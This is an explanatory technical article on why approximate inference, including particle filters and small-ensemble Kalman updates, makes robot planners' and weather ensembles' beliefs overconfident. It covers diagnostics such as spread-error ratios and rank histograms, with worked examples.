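# How approximate inference makes planning agents overconfident

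## What is a planning agent's belief, and when is it overconfident?

A planning agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions by using a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to. Warehouse robots, self-driving cars and some game-playing programs work this way. Such an agent rarely observes everything relevant to its choice, so it keeps a probability distribution, called its belief, over what it cannot observe. Approximate inference methods compute this belief roughly, usually because computing it exactly would take too long. A rough belief can be wrong in many ways, but it is especially troublesome for a planner when it is too narrow, because the agent then plans as though it knew the state of the world more precisely than it does. Statisticians and weather forecasters call such a belief overconfident, or underdispersed.

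A robot has to drive down a corridor past a crate, and its camera gives only a rough reading of how far the crate sticks out from the wall. If the robot passes wide, it loses time or scrapes the opposite wall. If it passes close, it may hit the crate. Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, handle this problem by drawing a "shadow" around the obstacle, a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer picks a small ε in advance. A path that stays out of the shadow hits the obstacle with probability at most ε. The shadow is computed from a probability distribution over where the obstacle might be. If that distribution is too narrow, the shadow is too small and the guarantee is false, even though the geometry is correct.

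### Hidden states, observations and POMDPs

The crate's position is part of the hidden state, which consists of the facts about the world that matter to the task but that the agent cannot read off directly. The agent instead receives an observation that depends on the state, in this case a noisy distance reading from the camera. An observation model gives the probability of each reading for each possible position of the crate. A transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The robot's transition model covers both its own movement and the chance that somebody bumps the crate. Zhu (2026) builds an account of learned world models from these same parts in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*.

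They are part of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard formal model of acting when the state is hidden. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, define it for robots by seven items: the states, the actions, the transition function, the observations, the observation function, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to maximize its expected discounted reward. In the corridor, the reward might be +10 for reaching the far end, −100 for a collision and −1 for every second on the way.

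The best action can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, which grows with every step. The agent doesn't need to store that history, because its belief, the probability of each state given the history, is a sufficient statistic. This means the belief keeps everything in the history that bears on future decisions. A planner can therefore treat the belief as the state, which turns the POMDP into an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs, as *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) recounts. But the planner then has no other source of information, so it can't check the belief when it evaluates a path past the crate.

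### The Bayes filter

An agent keeps its belief current with a two-step recursion, the Bayes filter. Write b(s) for the probability that the belief gives to state s. After the agent takes action a, it first predicts, by pushing the old belief through the transition model:

b⁻(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), with the sum running over all states s.

When observation o arrives, it updates, by multiplying each predicted probability by the probability of that observation:

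b′(s′) = P(o | s′) b⁻(s′) / P(o).

The divisor P(o) only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. If the state is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose the crate is either flush with the wall or sticking out, with probability 0.5 each, and the camera is right 80 percent of the time. The camera reports "flush". The update multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 for flush and 0.5 by 0.2 for sticking out, and after rescaling, the probability of flush is 0.8. While the robot rolls forward, there is a 10 percent chance that a passer-by shifts the crate to the other position, so the predict step lowers the probability of flush to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second report of "flush" raises it to about 0.92. Typically, as in this example, the belief becomes less certain after a predict step and more certain after an update.

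Weather forecasters use the same recursion under different names. According to *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (Fearnhead and Künsch, 2017), engineers call it filtering, while geophysicists call it data assimilation and call the result of the update the "analysis".

### Particles and ensembles

With two crate positions, the arithmetic is easy to do by hand. With ten crates and a hundred positions for each, the belief has to cover 10²⁰ joint states. Fearnhead and Künsch note that, except in special cases, neither step of the filter has an exact formula, because both involve an integral over a state that may have very many dimensions.

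Planning with the belief is even harder. With 5 actions and 10 possible observations at each step, there are about 10³⁴ possible histories after 20 steps. Researchers call this growth the curse of history. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* adds that this holds even when the observations contain no randomness. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), the problem becomes undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps.

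So agents approximate their beliefs, usually with a sample of possible states. The robot replaces its distribution over crate positions with, say, 20 positions. Equally weighted samples form an ensemble, each of them a member, while samples that carry individual weights are called particles, though many authors use "particles" for both. *POrTAL* (2025), a planning algorithm for robots, stores its belief as k equally weighted sample states, so the probability of any state is the fraction of samples equal to it. Sampling is practical because the agent needs only a simulator it can run forward, with no explicit formulas for the probabilities. Planners that search a tree of possible futures rely heavily on it. POMCP, a planner that Silver and Veness published in 2010, keeps a set of particles at each node of its tree. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) contrasts such methods with planners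 that update beliefs exactly, which work only on small problems.

The predict step is easy with samples, because the agent only has to run the simulator once for each. Methods differ in the update step. A particle filter leaves the samples where they are and reweights them, giving more weight to crate positions that explain the camera reading well. It then resamples, copying particles with high weight and dropping those with low weight. An ensemble Kalman filter keeps the weights equal and moves the ensemble members toward the observation. The gain determines how far they move, and the filter computes it from the ensemble's own variances and covariances.

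### The exact update in one dimension

For a single unknown number with Gaussian uncertainty, no approximation is necessary, and the exact answer gives a standard by which to judge the approximate ones. Let the unknown be the distance x by which the crate sticks out. Before the reading, the belief has mean m and variance P. The camera returns y, which equals x plus noise of variance R. The gain is then

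K = P / (P + R),

the new mean is m + K(y − m), and the new variance is

(1 − K)P = PR / (P + R).

These equations are the scalar case of the Kalman filter in Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024), *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*. The gain K is the fraction of the surprise, y − m, that the agent adds to its mean. K is near 0 when the camera is very noisy (large R), so the mean barely moves, and near 1 when the camera is very accurate (small R), so the new mean almost equals the reading.

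If P = R = 1, with distance measured in units of 10 centimetres, then K = 0.5 and the new variance is 0.5. The agent's estimate moves halfway to the reading, and its standard deviation falls from 10 centimetres to about 7.

The formula for the variance does not include the reading y, so the belief narrows by the same amount whether the camera's reading is close to the prediction or far from it. If P starts out wrong, a surprising reading does not correct it in this filter.

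### Overconfidence as a gap

A natural way to judge whether a belief is too narrow is to compare its width with the error that the agent actually makes. Bach and colleagues prove that the exact belief's variance, averaged over the observations that might arrive, equals the mean squared error of its mean. In the worked example, the error in the mean after the update combines half of the old error with half of the camera's noise, so its mean square is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the variance that the formula gave.

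A belief is overconfident when its stated variance is smaller than the mean squared error of its mean, or equivalently when its spread (its standard deviation) is smaller than its typical error. It is overdispersed when its variance is larger than that mean squared error. Both quantities are averages over many cases, because even a good belief will sometimes have a large error and a bad one a small error. Forecasters have built several diagnostics on this comparison.

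An agent may use the wrong prior variance in its update. Suppose the true values stay at P = R = 1 and the agent uses 0.5, 1 or 2 for P. The effect on the robot follows from a rule in *BLT* (2026), a path planner that keeps the robot clear of obstacles by its own radius plus a multiple of the belief's standard deviation. In *BLT* the uncertainty is about the robot's own position, but only the gap between robot and obstacle matters. In one dimension, a margin meant to cover 95 percent of cases is 1.96 standard deviations.

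| Prior variance used | Gain | Stated variance after update | Actual mean squared error | "95 percent" margin | Actual share of errors beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too small) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 11 cm | 13% |
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14 cm | 5% |
| 2 (too large) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 16 cm | 3% |

The agents in the top and bottom rows estimate the crate's position equally well, and only slightly worse than the best possible. However, their stated uncertainties differ by a factor of two, and one agent misses its margin four times as often as the other. An engineer who checked only the accuracy of the estimates could not tell the two agents apart.

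Matching variance to error is a modest standard. A robot that ignored its camera and always kept P = 1 would meet it, even though its squared error would be twice what it could have been. Variance also doesn't capture everything about a belief. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* gives the example of two cells, each of which holds an object with probability one half. In one belief, exactly one cell is occupied; in the other, both are or neither is. The means and standard deviations are identical, but if the cells were gaps a robot had to choose between, only the first belief would guarantee a way through.

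### Sampling error and model error

A belief can be wrong because of sampling error or model error, which need different fixes. Sampling error comes from using few samples and would vanish with infinitely many. If a robot draws 20 crate positions from a Gaussian belief of variance 1, their variance will typically be off by about a third in either direction; with 2,000 positions, it will be off by about 3 percent. Model error lies in the transition or observation model, and more samples do not reduce it. If the robot's model leaves out the passers-by who shift the crate, the predict step never widens the belief between readings, and the belief comes out too narrow however many samples the robot uses.

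*High Dimensional Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2025) shows mathematically that, with an accurate model, the squared error from using an ensemble of n members shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With an inaccurate model, the model's own error remains however many members are added, so once the sampling error is smaller than the model error, adding members barely improves accuracy. Both kinds of error can make an ensemble too narrow. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) describes the usual practice of artificially widening the ensemble as a pragmatic way to account for both together. This can work in practice, but it obscures which error caused the narrowing.

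Increasing the number of samples does not always reduce the problem. *Inaccuracy of Ensemble-Based Covariance Propagation, Beyond Sampling Error* (2025) reports experiments in which the ensemble's mean was accurate but its covariances were badly wrong, and the covariance errors stayed roughly constant as the ensemble grew. These errors came from how the members carried the covariance forward in time. A planning agent has further sources of error. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) separates four, of which only two concern the current belief: error in the learned model and error from representing the belief with particles. The other two are error from simulating too few futures and a bias from assuming that the state will become fully visible after the next step.

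### Errors in the other direction

Under these definitions, approximation can widen a belief as well as narrow it. Random error can make a sample variance too large or too small, and a further argument is needed to show that updating a small ensemble tends to make the belief too narrow. In robotics, the more familiar complaint is that planners are too cautious. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) cites several studies of planners that cap the probability of collision, in which robots collided far less often than the cap allowed. *U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that approximations that simplify computation can leave a robot with no path through a narrow space.

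These cases do not quite show that the beliefs were too wide. A planner often makes conservative simplifications when it calculates risk from its belief, such as treating a round robot as a square or adding up the risks from separate obstacles as if the robot could hit only one of them. The resulting collision probability can be too high even when the belief is correct or somewhat too narrow. The direction of the error has to be shown separately for the belief and for the planner.

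A belief that is too wide can also be unsafe. Serfling and colleagues describe "probability dilution", in which a belief is so spread out that no single place seems dangerous. Suppose the robot's path covers a strip half a metre across, centred on the crate's most likely position. The calculated chance of a hit is 68 percent if the belief has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, but only 4 percent if the standard deviation is 5 metres. A planner that accepts up to a 5 percent chance of a hit would therefore drive straight ahead in the second case.

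### Why weather forecasting is a useful comparison

Weather forecasting has the same problem in an extreme form. *Comparing an Ensemble Kalman Filter to a 4DVAR Data Assimilation System* (2026) repeats a 2004 source's figures of one to ten million variables in a forecasting model and about ten thousand conventional observations. Satellites have since added many observations, but ensembles are still tiny compared with the number of variables. The experimental global system in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) ran with 20 and with 40 members. Its ensembles were underdispersed, more so with 40, which suggests that a shortage of samples was not the only cause. Forecasters can check for this routinely because each day's weather shows how far off they were, but few robots have a record like that.

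The comparison with weather forecasting has limits. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences between ensemble members grow and restore some of the spread that updates remove. A crate standing in a corridor has no such dynamics, so a robot's belief about it does not regain spread this way. More important, a forecasting system does not choose actions, and its forecast does not change the weather. A robot uses its belief to choose where to drive, which determines what its camera can see next.

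## How do weather forecasters detect overconfidence, and how common is it now?

Even a good belief sometimes has a large error, so weather forecasters judge an ensemble over many forecasts, checking each one against what happened. Their two main tests are the spread-error ratio, which compares the width of the ensembles with the size of their errors, and the rank histogram, which counts how often the true value fell at each rank among the members.

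### The spread-error ratio

To compute the ratio, a forecaster takes the sample variance of each ensemble (dividing by n − 1, where n is the number of members) and averages it over all the forecasts. The forecaster then averages the squared difference between the ensemble mean and the truth over the same forecasts. The ratio is

√[ (n + 1)/n × average variance / mean squared error ].

A spread-skill ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 means that it is overdispersed.

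The factor (n + 1)/n corrects for ensemble size. If the truth and the members are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², the mean squared distance from the centre of the distribution is σ² for the truth and σ²/n for the ensemble mean. The expected squared error is the sum of the two, σ²(1 + 1/n), so even a perfect ensemble has an error slightly larger than its spread. Without the correction, a perfect ensemble of 3 members would score 0.87 and one of 50 members 0.99. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, point out that the formula holds even without independence, as long as the truth is exchangeable with the members, meaning that swapping the truth with any member would leave the statistics unchanged.

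Two things can lower the ratio even when the spread is right. One is a constant bias. A cold bias of one degree, for example, adds one square degree to the mean squared error. Forecasters can avoid this by first subtracting the average bias at each location. The other is noise in the measurements used as the truth. A thermometer reading differs from the forecast partly because of the thermometer's own error, so forecasters have to subtract the variance of the measurement noise from the mean squared error.

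### The rank histogram

To build a rank histogram, the forecaster sorts the members of each ensemble from lowest to highest and records where the truth falls among them. With n members there are n + 1 possible slots, including one below all the members and one above. If the truth is exchangeable with the members, every slot is equally likely, and the counts over many forecasts form a flat histogram. If the ensemble is overconfident, the truth falls outside its range too often on both sides, so the two outer slots fill up and the histogram is U-shaped. An overdispersed ensemble gives a dome, and a biased one gives a slope.

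Here are eight days of temperature forecasts from an ensemble of three members that always lie one degree apart.

| Day | Members (°C) | Observed (°C) | Squared error of mean | Slot of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 10, 11 | 13 | 9 | above all |
| 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 12.5 | 0.25 | between second and third |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 4 | below all |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 7.5 | 2.25 | above all |
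| 5 | 8, 9, 10 | 6 | 9 | below all |
| 6 | 10, 11, 12 | 13 | 4 | above all |
| 7 | 12, 13, 14 | 12.5 | 0.25 | between first and second |
| 8 | 9, 10, 11 | 8.5 | 2.25 | below all |

Each ensemble has a variance of 1, which the size correction raises to 1.33. The mean squared error is 31/8, or about 3.9, so the ratio is √(1.33/3.9), or about 0.59. The four slots, from lowest to highest, have counts of 3, 1, 1 and 3. A flat histogram would have 2 in each.

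Eight days are far too few to judge whether an ensemble is overconfident. Even with a perfect three-member ensemble, the truth falls outside the range of the forecasts on half of all days, and it would do so on six or more days out of eight about 14 percent of the time. Real evaluations use hundreds of starting dates and thousands of locations.

### From physics to neural networks

Several groups introduced the rank histogram in 1996 and 1997, when operational ensembles were only a few years old. In 2005 Buizza and colleagues compared three global ensembles based on physical equations, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the Canadian and US weather services. They found too little spread in all three. Forecasters have since widened their ensembles in several ways, including by adding random perturbations inside the models.

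Many new ensembles come from neural networks trained on past weather. The global ones usually learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and researchers usually treat ERA5 as the truth when they test them. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a global model of this kind and compares it with GenCast, an earlier neural ensemble. *Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) describes a global model meant for both weather and climate. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that starts from raw observations instead, so it also has to do data assimilation.

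Two other systems cover smaller areas and shorter times. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov et al., 2025) forecasts storms and other weather over the contiguous United States on a 6-kilometre grid. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai et al., 2026) predicts radar images of rain over the next hour or two, a task called nowcasting.

| Ensemble | Members | Lead time | Spread-error ratio |
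|---|---|---|---|
| Radar nowcasts, US storms | 16 | 5 to 100 minutes | about 0.43 |
| HRRRCast, US weather in 2024 | 3 to 10 | forecasts of up to 48 hours | 0.6, average over selected variables |
| End-to-end system, global, 2018 | 7 | none (analysis time) | 0.60 on average, from 0.43 to 0.68 |
| End-to-end system, global, 2018 | 49 | days 1, 5 and 10 | 1.03, 0.95 and 0.93 |
| FourCastNet 3, global, 2020 | 50 | up to 24 hours | near 1, on the high side |
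| FourCastNet 3, global, 2020 | 50 | 24 to 200 hours | near 1, on the low side |
| ACE2.5-ERA5, daily steps, global, 2020 | 9 | day 5 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| ACE2.5-ERA5, 6-hourly steps, global, 2020 | 9 | day 3 | up to 1.15 |
| GenCast, global, 2020 | 50 | most lead times | above 1 |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, global, 2018 | 50 | day 1 | 1.24 |

These systems show that not every modern ensemble is overconfident, although they are not a random sample. The clearest cases of overconfidence are the two regional systems and the end-to-end system at analysis time. A ratio of 0.43 means that the typical error is 2.3 times the spread. A missing correction for ensemble size could not explain ratios this low, since applying it would raise 0.43 only to 0.44 with 16 members, and 0.6 only to 0.63 with 10.

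Most of the global ensembles score close to 1, and several have too much spread. ECMWF's ensemble had too little spread two decades ago. It now starts with too much and settles just above 1, according to the scores that Almeida and colleagues use for comparison. Bonev and colleagues find that GenCast has too much spread at most lead times.

The results also depend on the data used to check the forecasts. ERA5 is an estimate, and a network trained on it can share its errors, which makes the network look more accurate than it is when checked against ERA5. When Almeida and colleagues checked a version of their system against weather stations instead, the ratios were somewhat lower, between 0.84 and 0.93 for temperature and between 0.80 and 0.97 for wind speed.

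### Why some ensembles are too narrow and others are not

The most common explanation is that the ensemble leaves out a source of uncertainty. Abdi and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a forecast in a series of steps. Their ensemble members all start from the same estimate of the current weather and differ only in the initial noise, since the later steps add no randomness. Abdi and colleagues call the resulting spread adequate in their main text, but in an appendix they report the ratio of 0.6 and call the ensemble underdispersed. They plan to vary the starting weather between members and add noise during the later steps. Bonev and colleagues likewise suggest that FourCastNet 3 has less early spread than ECMWF's ensemble because it does not vary the starting weather.

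The end-to-end system is the most useful comparison for a planning agent because its two sources of spread can be measured separately. The network's encoder turns observations into an estimate of the current weather, and Almeida and colleagues add learned random noise to it. A second part of the network steps the weather forward a day at a time, using dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. At analysis time, only the encoder's noise is present, and the ensemble is much too narrow. A day later the ratio is 1.03, but nearly all of that spread comes from dropout. The encoder's noise alone would give a ratio of 0.37 on day 1 and 0.20 on day 10.

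This looks like one error compensating for another, and Almeida and colleagues tested this. They trained the forecasting part on analyses without noise, so that it could not learn to make up for uncertainty in its starting point. Its spread shrank, and the encoder's share of the variance on day 1 rose from 14 to 25 percent. They conclude that dropout compensates for missing uncertainty in the analysis, but only modestly. The analysis ensemble corresponds to an agent's belief just after an update. A robot that must decide now whether to squeeze past the crate acts on that belief, so spread that its model would add later doesn't help.

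The training objective also affects the spread. Many of these networks learn by minimizing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalizes a forecast distribution both for missing the truth and for being needlessly wide. McGibbon and colleagues found that training on the CRPS at each grid point alone made their ensemble too narrow. The ratio fell to between 0.89 and 0.93 by day 5 and to between 0.75 and 0.89 by day 15. Adding a second term, which scores the forecast's pattern at every spatial scale, brought the ratio close to 1. Their ensemble also became too narrow when they removed a bottleneck in the network that was unrelated to the score. Bonev and colleagues think a difference in training objectives probably explains why GenCast's forecasts tend to be too wide and FourCastNet 3's do not.

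Nagashima and colleagues explain their low ratio differently, saying that radar nowcasts commonly give up some calibration in exchange for sharp, realistic images of storms. Their ratio stays at about 0.43 from the first minutes to the last because the spread and the error grow together. Spread is only part of the problem, since some of the error in the ratio is probably bias towards too little rain. Their rank histogram has a U shape with more weight on the right, which means the observed rain exceeded every member more often than it fell below every member. At the two heaviest rain thresholds, their combined forecasts predicted such rain over an area only 35 and 21 percent as large as the area where it was observed.

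An ensemble's spread can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. ACE2.5-ERA5 is well calibrated for weather over two weeks. McGibbon and colleagues also ran it three times from 1940 to 2025, with observed sea temperatures and slightly different start dates, and compared each year's global average temperature with ERA5. The ERA5 value was often well outside the range of the three runs, usually above it. They warn against reading the spread as uncertainty about the climate.

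### Can an ensemble pass both tests and still be wrong?

Dirkson and Buehner, who work at Canada's environment ministry, argue that forecasters trust these tests too much. An ensemble can have a ratio of 1 and a flat histogram and still misjudge its uncertainty almost every day. They also show that widening an ensemble because its ratio is below 1 can make the forecasts worse.

Their main example is a model whose members swing too far from normal. Temperature is expressed as a departure from the seasonal average, in units of the real weather's standard deviation, so the real temperature has a variance of 1 over a season. Each member has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9 with the truth and with every other member. For a large ensemble, the variance within the ensemble is then 4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.4 and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is 1. The ratio of spread to error is therefore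 √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and the rank histogram is U-shaped, from which forecasters would usually conclude that the ensemble needs more spread.

The actual fault is that every ensemble member is twice as extreme as it should be. Halving each member's departure from normal corrects this completely. The alternative, a form of inflation, is to add random noise to the uncorrected members until the spread matches the error.

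| Version of the ensemble | Spread | Typical error | Ratio | Variance of a member over the season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| Every departure halved | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Noise added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.6 |

Halving the departures and adding noise both produce a ratio of 1 and a flat histogram, so these two tests do not distinguish the resulting versions. Halving the departures cuts the error by two thirds and leaves the ensemble narrower than it was at the start. Adding noise does not change the error of the ensemble mean and makes the members vary even more.

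The reason is visible in the algebra. If the forecasts have no constant bias, the expected gap between the corrected ensemble variance and the mean squared error is

Δσ² − 2ΔΣ.

Here Δσ² is the variance of a member over the season minus the variance of the truth, and ΔΣ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. Both are zero in a reliable ensemble, but the ratio equals 1 whenever the two terms cancel. In the version with added noise, Δσ² is 4.6 − 1 = 3.6 and 2ΔΣ is 2 × (3.6 − 1.8) = 3.6, so the terms cancel. Dirkson and Buehner found in simulations that the rank histogram is also flat when the terms cancel, provided that the members and the truth follow a joint normal distribution.

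The fault is visible on individual days. When the ensemble predicts unusual warmth, the actual temperature tends to fall among the coolest members, and when it predicts unusual cold, among the warmest. These errors balance out over a whole season, so both tests can miss the fault. They can also miss the opposite fault, in which the members vary too little over the season and the actual temperature tends to fall among the most extreme members on unusual days.

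Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in a working system, Canada's 20-member global ensemble. They examined five-day forecasts of temperature about a kilometre above the ground over two months of summer. In a large part of the southeastern United States, the members varied substantially more than the real temperature did. Yet after the average bias was removed, the ensemble's spread matched its error and the histogram was nearly flat. The ensemble still gave too high a probability to extreme heat. The problem can therefore occur in practice, but two months of forecasts for one region are not enough to show how common it is.

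Their proposed replacement has three parts, which a forecaster computes separately for each location and lead time:

- the average of the members minus the average of the truth;
- the variance of a member over the whole period minus the variance of the truth;
- the correlation between two members minus the correlation between a member and the truth.

For a reliable ensemble, all three differences are zero, and they cannot cancel because they are not summed. In the example above, the original ensemble has a second difference of 3 and the other two are zero, which points to rescaling as the remedy. After the noise is added, the second difference grows to 3.6 and the third is no longer zero.

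The critique does not change the definition of overconfidence. The original ensemble in the example is overconfident because its spread is smaller than its error, but it does not follow that the ensemble needs widening. Dirkson and Buehner find that this inference is safe when the members vary over time as much as the truth does. The opposite inference, that an ensemble with too much spread needs narrowing, is more reliable. Wherever spread exceeded error in their calculations, the right correction did reduce the spread. So a ratio of 0.6 means that HRRRCast users should expect larger errors than the spread suggests, but it is not by itself a reason for the developers to add noise.

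### What an agent would need to test its own belief

These tests can also be used outside weather forecasting. A robot could run them on its belief about the crate if it stored that belief at each decision and later learned where the crate had been. The true position is always available in a simulator, and engineers can measure it with ceiling cameras in a test building. A robot at work may learn the position only when it gets close enough for an accurate reading, and sometimes it never will.

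Without the true state, the robot can test its belief against held-out observations, which are readings it did not use to form that belief. It can't use a reading it has already included, because the update has pulled the belief towards that reading. Every new reading is held out until the robot uses it, so the robot can always check its belief before an update by testing its prediction of the next reading. To check the belief after the update, it needs another reading from a sensor whose noise is independent of the first.

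Suppose the robot keeps 20 members and its belief after an update has a variance of 0.5, in the earlier units of 10 centimetres. It compares its mean with held-out camera readings whose noise has a variance of 1. If the belief is right, the mean squared difference should be 0.5 × 21/20 + 1, or about 1.53. If the robot measures 1.8 instead, subtracting 1 for the camera leaves an error of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.81, which suggests overconfidence. But if the camera's noise variance is really 1.3, the remaining error is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. Unless the robot knows its camera's noise well, it cannot tell whether its belief is too narrow or the camera is noisier than specified.

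Estimating the ratio also requires many cases. With normally distributed errors and N independent cases, the standard error of the ratio is roughly 1/√(2N) of its value. The robot would need about 200 encounters with crates to tell a ratio of 0.9 from a ratio of 1 with reasonable confidence. A hundred readings of the same crate provide much less information than readings of a hundred different crates, because errors on the same crate are related. Almeida and colleagues have the same problem with weather on neighbouring days, so they widen their error bars.

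Dirkson and Buehner's three differences also apply to the robot. Over many corridors, its sampled crate positions should have the same average and variance as the real positions, and two samples from one belief should correlate with each other as strongly as each does with the truth. Splitting the record by situation would also help, for example into crates the robot believed were far out and crates it believed were flush with the wall. A belief that is too narrow for the first group and too wide for the second could pass both standard tests when averaged over all corridors, and the robot would still misjudge the gap each time it mattered.

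## Why does updating a small ensemble leave it too narrow?

An ensemble can be too narrow even when the agent's model is perfect and its sensor is exactly as noisy as specified, because the update removes too much spread. The ensemble Kalman filter is the clearest example because its update takes only a few lines of algebra. Geir Evensen introduced the filter in 1994, and *Fluctuations and Long-Time Stability of Multivariate Ensemble Kalman Filters* (Del Moral, Nasri and Rémillard, 2026) lists it among the most widely used methods for forecasting systems with very many variables.

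### The ensemble Kalman filter as an algorithm

Let the state be a vector x, for example with one entry for the position of each crate in the corridor. A matrix H picks out the entries that the sensor measures, and R is the covariance matrix of the sensor's noise. With n members, one cycle of the filter has five steps:

1. Run each member xᵢ through the model, with its own random draw of any noise that the model includes.
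2. Compute the ensemble mean x̄ and the sample covariance P̂ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ / (n − 1).
3. Compute the gain K = P̂Hᵀ(HP̂Hᵀ + R)⁻¹.
4. For each member, draw a random error εᵢ from the distribution of the sensor's noise and add it to the reading: yᵢ = y + εᵢ.
5. Move each member to xᵢ + K(yᵢ − Hxᵢ).

The moved members are the new belief, and the next cycle starts from them. For a single crate, H is 1 and the gain is P̂/(P̂ + R), the same form as in the exact update. But the exact filter calculates the prior variance from the model, while the ensemble filter estimates it in step 2 from a handful of members. Most of the lost spread comes from the error in that estimate.

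### A noisy variance becomes a small one

Suppose the true prior variance P and the camera's noise variance R are both 1, so the exact updated variance, PR/(P + R), is 0.5. One small ensemble has a sample variance of 0.5 and another has a sample variance of 1.5. Their average is 1, which matches the true prior variance. The update formula turns 0.5 into 0.33 and 1.5 into 0.60, and the average of those is 0.47, which is smaller than the exact value of 0.5.

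This happens because the updated variance is a concave function of the prior variance, P. It rises steeply when P is small and levels off towards R when P is large, since a very uncertain belief ends up about as uncertain as the reading. Overestimating P therefore raises the updated variance by less than underestimating P by the same amount lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of any concave function is at most the function of the average. Majda and Tong (2016) show in *Performance of Ensemble Kalman filters in large dimensions* that this also holds for covariance matrices, which cover many variables at once.

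Whitaker and Hamill (2002) measured the effect in *Ensemble Data Assimilation without Perturbed Observations* by repeating a single update a million times. Each time, they drew five members from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and updated them with a reading whose noise also had variance 1. The sample variance averaged 1 before the update, as it should, but about 0.44 afterward instead of 0.5. Because the bias comes from the formula itself, they concluded that every ensemble method built on the Kalman update should have it.

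Meanwhile the actual error goes up. Like the mean of any five members drawn from the right distribution, the ensemble mean starts with an expected squared error of 1 + 1/5. The update keeps a fraction 1 − K of that error and adds a fraction K of the camera's noise. The expected squared error afterwards is

E[(1 − K)²(1 + 1/5) + K²].

Here K = P̂/(P̂ + 1) varies between ensembles. For Gaussian samples, K is independent of the ensemble mean and 4P̂ follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. That gives E[(1 − K)²] ≈ 0.336 and E[K²] ≈ 0.227, and the total is about 0.63.

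The five-member filter has a mean squared error of 0.63, whereas exact inference would have 0.5. The filter's stated variance is only 0.44, so it appears more accurate than exact inference even though it is less accurate. Even with the correction for ensemble size, the spread-error ratio is only 0.92.

| Members | Average stated variance | Actual mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.445 | 0.630 |
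| 10 | 0.474 | 0.557 |
| 20 | 0.487 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Exact inference | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For a single crate, the bias almost disappears with 20 members. Hodyss, Campbell and Whitaker, in *Observation-Dependent Posterior Inflation for the Ensemble Kalman Filter*, derive approximate formulas for both columns, which give 0.44 and 0.61 for five members. They also find that the actual error depends on the reading. If the camera's reading equals the centre of the prior, the five-member filter's mean squared error is about 0.57. If the reading is three units away, the error is about 0.85, because a wrong gain adds more error when it multiplies a larger gap between reading and prediction. The stated variance averages 0.44 in both cases, so the filter is more overconfident when the reading is far from the prior's centre. In the exact Gaussian update, the expected error is the same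 for every reading.

### One reading shared by all members

Step 4 of the algorithm, which adds noise to a reading that is already noisy, corrects a mistake in early versions of the filter. In those versions every member moved towards the same reading. The update then multiplies each member's deviation from the mean by 1 − K, so the new variance is (1 − K)²P. The correct variance is

(1 − K)²P + K²R.

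The second term, KRKᵀ in matrix form, is the variance that the camera's noise adds to the estimate. When all members use the same reading, they all take on the same error, so it does not appear in the differences between them. With P = R = 1, the ensemble's variance is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.5. Burgers, van Leeuwen and Evensen pointed out this underestimate in *Analysis Scheme in the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (1998).

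This loss is unrelated to sampling. Burgers and colleagues demonstrated it with 1,000 members on a smooth curve measured at ten points. The prior variance was 1 and the noise variance 0.5, so the variance at the measured points should have fallen to about a third, but the old scheme reduced it to about a ninth. Both schemes gave almost identical estimates of the curve, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

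Evensen's original test did not reveal the error for a similar reason. The noise variance was only 0.02, against a prior variance of 1, so the correct updated variance was 0.0196, and the faulty scheme should have given 0.00038. The difference is less than 2 percent of the prior variance, small enough to pass for sampling noise, even though the faulty value was about fifty times too small.

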